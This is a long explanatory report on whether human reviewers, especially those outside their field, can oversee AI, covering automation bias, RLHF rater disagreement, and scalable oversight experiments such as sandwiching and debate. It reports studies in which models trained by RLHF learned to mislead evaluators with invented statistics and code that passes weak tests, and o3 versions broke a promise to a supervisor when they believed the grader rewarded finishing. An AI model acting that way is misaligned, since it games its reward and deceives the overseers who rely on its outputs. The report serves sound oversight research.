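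An older experiment did include people working without AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) looks back on this 2023 study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom were given a difficult case about brand strategy. Solving it required combining figures in a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4, then a new model, handled the figures but missed an important clue in the notes. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had a short introduction to writing prompts.

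Current models are far stronger, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but it remains more useful as evidence about people. The consultants were working in their own field, most would have solved the case by themselves, and the answer that misled them had left something out. The cardiologist with the gout plan is in the same situation, except that the cardiologist may not have been able to find the missing fact alone.

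*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, mentions a simulated diagnostic task in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI help. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

However, professionals sometimes rely on AI too little. In experiments reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgements as independent evidence. If both are based on the same X-ray, they will often be wrong together, so agreement between them should add less confidence than agreement with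 an independent opinion would.

These findings are largely compatible. A reviewer who can't reliably tell correct advice from wrong advice will accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice, as the doctors outside radiology did. Whether researchers call that too much trust or too little depends largely on how often the AI in their experiment was wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the flawed half of the physician trial, 50% were. If the AI were right 98% of the time, nearly all of the reviewer's rejections would be mistakes, and the same habits would look more like too little trust.

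### The comparison that is still missing

Set side by side, the experiments differ in what they measured as much as in how far people were from their own field.

| Study | Distance from field | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Own and adjacent, different people | Rejection of wrong and correct advice on X-rays | Both pieces of wrong advice rejected by 28% of radiologists and 17% of other doctors |
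| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Own and adjacent, different people | Acceptance of correct advice, with and without marks | Clear gain from marks only outside radiology |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | Own, adjacent and distant, different people | Quality of articles written with AI | Marketers matched the writers, technologists did not |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Own | Accuracy on mammograms with wrong suggestions | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |
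| Dong and colleagues | Own for teaching, mixed for the subjects taught | Detection of planted errors in an AI's ratings | 44% caught, 10% false alarms |
| Goulas and colleagues | Own | Correction of a wrong grade | Harsh grades corrected less under an AI label |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Not sorted by specialty | Diagnosis with sound or flawed advice | 84.9% with sound advice, 73.3% with flawed |
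| Boston Consulting Group experiment, in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* | Own | Solving a case that GPT-4 got wrong | 84.5% without AI, 70.6% or 60% with it |

None of these studies tested the same professionals in both their own field and a neighboring one. The 2021 X-ray experiment comes closest and would not be hard to extend. Radiologists and internists could each review a batch of AI X-ray diagnoses and a batch of AI drug plans for hospital patients. This would show whether the radiologists were simply more careful than the internists.

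The extended experiment would need many more errors per person. With only two errors each, a doctor's hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and even with 20 it would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The errors should come from a current model, and some of them should depend on specialist knowledge. Comparison with a group working without AI would show whether the advice did any harm.

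Reviewers would also need to state their confidence as a percentage and be able to pass a case to someone else. In all eight experiments, participants had to give their own answer, so no experiment tested whether professionals notice when a case falls outside their specialty.

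## What happens when raters outside their field supply the training signal?

A doctor who accepted wrong advice in one of those experiments got one diagnosis wrong, but a rater's mistake in RLHF can affect a model that answers questions for millions of people. The same rater may have to compare two answers about gout and two about contract law on the same day.

### From comparisons to a reward model

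To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer, developers usually rely on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is an answer's score, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The number β is the rater's reliability. A rater with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the answer with the higher score.

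Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. If β is 1 and raters prefer answer A in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 higher than the other answer's. If they prefer A in only 25% of comparisons, its score is about 1.1 lower, even if A is correct.

The standard method pools all raters' comparisons and drops the record of who made each one, as *PEBS* (2026) points out. Some researchers give each rater their own reliability parameter, β, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that β stays the same in every context. A cardiologist would therefore count as equally reliable on heart valves and on gout.

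That simplification would do little harm if unreliable raters made only random errors. In the formula, a rater with a β of 0.3 picks the better of two answers 57% of the time when the gap is 1. With a thousand such raters, the majority would almost certainly be right. The simplification does more harm when raters tend to make the same mistake, because extra ratings then increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

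### How often raters agree

Raters can disagree because someone was careless, because they want different things from an answer, or because some know more than others. An agreement rate does not separate these causes. Two people who choose at random between two answers will agree 50% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, paid raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73% of the time. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so much of the disagreement was probably because one of them had missed something or read it differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers had screened those raters partly for agreement with the researchers. Anthropic did not screen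 for agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Some of this disagreement came from the question raters were asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety. People who see the same strengths and weaknesses in two answers can still weigh them differently when they choose between them.

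Expert raters do not agree with each other much more often than non-experts. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on work from 44 occupations, professionals compared finished pieces of work from their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed 71% of the time. The tasks are too different from the early summaries for a fair comparison, but a developer who saw only the agreement rates, 71% and 72%, could not tell which group was the experts.

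In HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with AI models, physicians judge whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said it at random at that rate would split on only about 35% of cases, so the 22.5% reflects less agreement than it seems to. Physicians' odds of disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously phrased. Questions on which medicine has no settled answer produced no extra disagreement.

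### Carelessness, values and knowledge

Asking a rater the same question twice can reveal carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated or very similar items in two datasets. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0. Raters' scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other.

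Ghafouri and colleagues think many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up on the spot. They don't attribute all of the inconsistencies to inattention, because these also appeared among raters who had passed attention checks.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the dataset on harm, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the errors did not cancel out. The labels therefore depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, but the new labels aren't necessarily better, since a rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model, as the researchers acknowledge.

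Careful experts can disagree because their values differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems. They used the same detailed scales and practised together for 90 minutes first, but their reliability still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality they were rating. On this measure, 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

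The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a high score required the AI to remind the user that it was not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 96% of the cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2. More medical knowledge would not settle that disagreement, and an average score of 3 would match neither psychiatrist's view.

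Three raters are too few to show how common such splits are. The interviews are stronger evidence than the reliability coefficients, because the coefficients are also low when the answers are all about equally good and there is little real difference for the raters to agree on.

In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to questions on which their country's communities may differ. Three people saw each question and could accept any number of its three answers. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers won majority support, and a reward model trained on a single winner would learn only one of them. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-backed answers, so the 79% is weak evidence by itself. Participants' written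 reasons are more persuasive, as is the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Missing knowledge is harder to detect. Two cardiologists who both approve the gout plan agree perfectly, would probably approve it again next week, and can give sensible reasons. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that even experts may agree closely while sharing the same biases. Only someone who knows about azathioprine, or a record of what happened to the patient, would reveal the cardiologists' mistake.

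The right choice of raters depends on the question. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that raters who supply evidence about a fact should be chosen for their knowledge, while raters who speak for the public should be a representative sample. Coyne considers agreement between raters a reasonable check on factual questions, but not when raters speak for the public, because people may legitimately differ. But agreement about a fact is reassuring only if the raters would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

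### Specialists and general raters on the same items

Few datasets record who gave each rating, and fewer have specialists and general raters judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, which does both. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of its 10,461 pairs of AI answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a verdict.

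To avoid breaking so many ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and preferred opposite answers on 9.2%. These were probably the easier pairs, so the groups may differ more often on the rest. However, the dataset has no answer key, and the experts may sometimes have been wrong.

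When Jha used the ratings to rank six AI models, both groups produced the same order. A developer who checked only the ranking would miss any effect of the choice of raters on a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons. The rankings also matched partly because of luck and the small number of models. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching raters would change the rank of at least one.

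Three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained those models on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha did not test this explanation. If so, replacing human raters with AI judges might preserve the crowd's blind spots.

HealthBench seems to offer a more direct test, because its physicians come from many specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when rating outside their specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had rated, which makes a real effect easy to miss. Disagreement is also the wrong measure here, since physicians outside their specialty may all approve the same bad answer.

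### The expertise problem

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) was an early paper to treat a rater's reliability as varying with the question. In its version of the formula, β, the rater's reliability, is high for comparisons near the centre of the rater's expertise and falls with distance from it. The "expertise problem" is that the training algorithm isn't given any rater's β, so it has to estimate whose feedback is reliable on which question.

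They tested this in two standard simulations, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a cart or to make a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters, each with a different area of expertise, compared short clips of the program's attempts. The walking program earned an average reward of 259 when the algorithm picked a rater at random for each comparison, and 890 when the algorithm always picked the rater with the highest β. The pole program averaged 396 and 756, but its five runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain.

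The algorithm could pick the best rater only because the researchers had given it every rater's β, which no developer knows for real people. Some comparisons fell outside all four raters' expertise, and even the best available rater judged those poorly.

Later methods try to estimate reliability from the ratings themselves. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β vary with the context and fits it together with the reward model. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that accounts for who gave each label. The method raised accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points on datasets where raters varied widely in quality, but made no difference where trained raters were about equally good. On one dataset of toxic comments, a model trained on majority votes scored 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for one trained on the raw labels,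 because unreliable raters outvoted the others. These methods could still fail when most raters share a mistake, because the one specialist who disagrees would look unreliable.

The simulated raters made no such shared mistakes. A low β made them choose almost at random, whereas a real rater who lacks the relevant knowledge can still judge the two answers by their tone, length and layout.

### When the wrong answer looks better

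An invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and a rater picks it with probability σ(βu − s). The gap in real quality, u, is set at 1. The rater's knowledge of the field, β, is set at 3 for a specialist and 0.3 for an outsider. The new term, s, is the extra surface appeal of the wrong answer. In the gout example, the wrong plan might be short and confidently worded, while the right one includes a discussion of azathioprine and a request for blood tests.

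| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist picks the correct answer | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Outsider picks the correct answer | 57% | 33% | 15% |
| Two specialists agree | 91% | 79% | 61% |
| Two outsiders agree | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| Majority of three outsiders is correct | 61% | 26% | 6% |

As s rises from 1 to 2, outsiders become less accurate but agree more, because the same attractive wrong answer misleads them. Specialists agree less, because some of them now choose that answer too. At s = 2, a developer who kept the group with higher agreement would keep the outsiders, who are wrong 85% of the time. Asking three outsiders instead of one helps when s is 0 but does harm when s is 1 or 2.

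Adding a few specialists to a large pool would not fix this. At s = 1, specialists would have to supply about 31% of the ratings before the pool preferred the correct answer more often than not. At s = 2, they would have to supply about 60%.

Flattery is one documented form of surface appeal. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model was too flattering.

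Training can also change s. A model trained to earn high scores will improve whatever raises them. In this example, a unit of surface appeal sways an outsider as much as 3.3 units of quality, while a specialist gives one unit of quality as much weight as three units of appeal. If appeal is no harder to produce than quality, training on outsiders' ratings will mostly produce appeal. The invented model therefore predicts that training will make wrong answers more convincing, especially in the fields that raters know least.

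### Answers that became more convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the first prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models in ways close to common practice and had people judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, which they could test with their own cases.

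For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, and a specific one on people's judgements of this kind of argument. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

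| | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

People approved of the output more often after training, although it was barely more likely to be correct. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In this report's terms, the evaluators' hit rate on those questions dropped from 53% to 30%. The invented model gives about the same result if s rises by 1 and the evaluators' knowledge stays the same.

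The evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. But the models had become better at arguing for wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotations and fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

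This is good evidence that training can make errors harder to see, though the models were tiny by current standards. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the people judging answers about a passage lacked time and might have found the truth if they had read the whole text. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, so the second prediction remains untested.

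### Models that learn what the grader wants

Because training reinforces whatever scores well, a model can produce convincing errors without representing anything about the people who will judge it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a more deliberate possibility, that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores the model's output.

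One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

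The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore affected its behavior much more later in training.

The experiment used no human raters and did not vary the subject, so it is not direct evidence about raters outside their field. But it suggests the problem could get worse if a model that adapts to its grader's preferences also learns which mistakes the grader can't recognise. Such a model might take less care over a gout plan when it expects a cardiologist to rate it. Højmark and colleagues did not test for this.

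### Do errors gather where raters know least?

Nobody appears to have shown that training a model on ratings from people outside their field leads it to make more convincing errors in that field. An experiment could train two copies of one model, one on cardiologists' ratings and one on rheumatologists', with both groups rating answers to the same questions from both fields. Specialists with plenty of time would then count the errors in each copy's answers. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained by cardiologists should make more convincing errors about gout, and the copy trained by rheumatologists should make more convincing errors about heart valves.

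Counting a finished model's errors by field would not show whether raters caused them. A model may do badly in an obscure field because its training data covered little of it, and developers will also struggle to find raters who know that field. Errors would then be common where raters are weak, even if the raters didn't cause them.

### Checkable answers and specialist raters

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as a known numerical answer or code that must pass tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is the best evidence that the reward caused the problem and that a better reward can correct it.

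But automatic checks can miss problems too. The same study used one to reward programs, and models learned to pass its two simple tests with code that didn't work. The o3 versions also became more responsive to the grader during training with automated graders. Many qualities can't be checked automatically at all. A program could compare the gout plan with a list of known drug interactions, but it would have trouble judging whether the plan suited a frail patient who lives alone. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may become less important as checkable rewards spread, but point out that these ratings remain central to safety training and evaluation.

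The other obvious remedy is to hire specialist raters, which is probably worth the money. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only very good ratings can improve them. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), researchers offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers in mathematics and 30 college subjects. If each comparison took an hour, as in GDPval, 10,000 comparisons would cost $2.5 million. A large AI company could afford that for a few important fields.

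Finding raters with the right expertise may be harder than paying them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that its raters may not be experts in every type of mathematics and coding problem, and that some preference pairs were hard to judge without the relevant expertise. A "maths expert" who works on statistics may be an adjacent reviewer for a proof in number theory.

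Specialists would also face answers that training had made more persuasive. In the invented model, they choose correctly 95% of the time when the wrong answer has no extra appeal (s = 0), 73% when s = 2, and 50% when s = 3.

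## Can assistance bring a non-specialist to a specialist's verdict?

Specialist raters are expensive, sometimes impossible to find, and of no use once an AI system outperforms them. Researchers on scalable oversight have therefore tried giving non-specialist reviewers help, usually from an AI system that may be wrong.

### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test such help before anyone has to depend on it. It is called sandwiching because the model can do the chosen task better than the non-specialists but not as well as the specialists. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain the procedure with Cotra's example of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

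The model's training data included far more medical research than any doctor could read, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-specialists can question the model, compare its answers or train it further until they are convinced that its advice is reliable, but they are not allowed to consult a doctor or a medical textbook. Doctors then judge the advice, ideally by comparing it with advice from a model that doctors supervised. If the advice is poor, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment.

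The aim is to find a method that non-specialists could use successfully on the first attempt, without a doctor to check the result. It has to give them good answers and good reason to trust those answers.

### An encouraging first result

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the specialists. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of them on specialised subjects. Another group answered questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which is too little time to read the story.

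| | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either the people or the model alone, but on the exam questions they still fell about 15 points short of the estimate for experts. The model is several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

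Each of these human averages comes from only four people. Each group had five, but the researchers left out one from each who had scored very highly without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). The person who scored 84% did better alone than the other four did with the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real reviewer would, although their scores barely improved as they went along.

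Help from the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. This produced almost certain answers to 84 exam questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

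### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants thought it had helped to cross-examine the model, for example by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or by restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that participants tended to do worse on the exam questions when the conversations were longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

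Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may have followed a simpler rule: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. A rough calculation shows that this rule could explain the whole gain. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as Bowman's participants did. The model also scored 57% when the researchers simply asked it each question. If people replaced all their guesses with its answers, they would score

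0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

which is what they did score with the model's help. They would have done so without catching any of its errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard. The evidence from conversation length isn't conclusive either, since a hard question could lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. The rule also doesn't fully explain the results for the short stories, where longer conversations were not associated with worse answers and the same calculation gives 72% instead of 77%. Participants in that task had a text to check against, and some asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

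If the cardiologist followed this rule, they would still catch the error about the heart valve but would approve the gout plan. The rule also becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't.

### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model answered exactly three-quarters correctly, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

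In the first study, 192 people answered one question on each topic, first alone and then after chatting with the model, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers taught them the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, but did not let them look anything up. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% with the model, a large gain, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer the model gave when asked directly.

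The published figures show how they lost those four points. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. To average 71% overall, they must have got about 82% right where the model was right. By departing from the model's answers, they gained about 9 points on its errors and lost about 13 on its correct answers. If we count correcting the model's error as a hit and rejecting its correct answer as a false alarm, rates of 38% and 18% give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6. The estimate for the doctors outside radiology who judged X-ray advice was 0.4, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

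Even the 38% overstates how many errors people caught. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer, so there was no error to catch. Another four people seem to have chosen the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful from the model. In 40 conversations, or about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong, people had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be harder to catch in this way.

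Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. The arguments seemed to help where the model was wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

### Looking things up

People in the second study had much more time and could search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they started. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. In one question, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list started with the exact meanings of the two verbs on offer.

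People with the list got 73% right and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did better than GPT-4's 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly worse. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-specialist, so better guidance might have helped.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell wrong answers from right ones, but not enough to make them doubt the wrong ones.

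Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, a cardiologist who spent 20 minutes checking the gout plan could confirm that allopurinol is the usual drug and that the dose is normal, and so become more confident in a dangerous plan.

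Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, so it can't show that seeing the AI's answer lowered scores in the main study. But people averaged about the same with the AI's answer and 20 minutes of research as with the research alone.

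Prior experience of medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect on the results. This is weak evidence against the idea that specialists make better reviewers, because few participants had relevant experience. Of the 116 people in the study, including the group without AI, only 16 had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned an invented language. The analysis also estimated the effect of each kind of experience across all 48 questions. If people with medical experience did better on the 12 questions about surgery, the other 36 would have diluted the difference.

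A test of domain-bounded vigilance would compare the medical participants' answers about surgery with their answers about law. Recchia and colleagues did not report that comparison, but their data should allow a rough version of it.

### Hearing one side or both

In consultancy, one AI, the consultant, argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. The researchers usually assign the answer, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. In "open" consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway, as GPT-4 did in Recchia's second study. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

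An AI consultant arguing for the gout plan would explain why allopurinol is the right drug. In a debate, the opposing AI would look for a reason to reject the plan, and might well point to the azathioprine in the patient's notes. The cardiologist would then only have to decide whether the objection was right, which they could check in a reference book without having known where to look for the problem.

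Early experiments with people gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that used questions about a short story. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models helped human judges in the same situation. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in Khan's study also agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

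Some of the benefit in these experiments may have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't see. The cardiologist has all the patient's notes but doesn't know how to interpret one of the lines. Carro and colleagues came closer to that situation by writing pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, and the second was that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, which the researchers had assigned to argue for one of the statements.

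| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

The rise in accuracy after a debate was statistically significant (p = .028). The debates changed the minds of about a third of the people who started out wrong, but only about a tenth of those who started out right. The consultant moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it, but still raised their confidence by 16 points.

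But the people who read debates started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. Their final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing and is far below a specialist's accuracy. The consultant was also a weak comparison, because it argued for the wrong statement half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. An AI that is usually right and argues for its own answer would be much harder to outperform. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

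Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions. In a separate group of 89 people, 50.6% were right about one statement before a debate, and 58.4% were right afterwards about a different statement on the same general topic. The corrected p-value was 1.0, so this result doesn't statistically support the claim. The researchers point out that this group did about as well as people who answered the same question before and after. But with so few people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of more than ten points in either direction.

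Combining several judges' answers looked more promising. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted the majority's choice as the group's answer. These groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65% if more confident judges had more weight. Discussion between judges didn't help, as those who discussed a debate were right 63% of the time beforehand and 62% afterward.

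### When AI judges stand in for people

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so many researchers test oversight methods on AI judges that are weaker than the models they assess. Carro and colleagues tested both people and AI judges, and got different results from the two. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before the debates and 79% after them, although that fall could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Two other models improved significantly after the researchers told them to start from a particular belief, which was false in half the cases. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but most of the AI judges did not become more accurate.

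One likely reason is that the AI judges already knew many of the answers. Before any debate, they were right about 80% of the time on average, on questions where people did about as well as guessing. A judge like that can't show how an uninformed person would react. Instructing it to hold a false belief doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. Its answers may reflect how it weighed the two instructions as much as how it weighed the arguments. Whether a method fails or succeeds with AI judges, the result may not carry over to people, so even a successful method needs testing on people before anyone relies on it.

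Experiments with AI judges can still suggest what to test in people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Judges did better with a critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to report the critic's objection without testing it. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

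Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say. But if people behave in the same way, a reviewer from an adjacent field could get more out of a debate than one from a distant field. Once the critic has mentioned azathioprine, a cardiologist can look up the interaction and understand what it means for this patient, while a tax lawyer may have to choose between two confident-sounding AIs.

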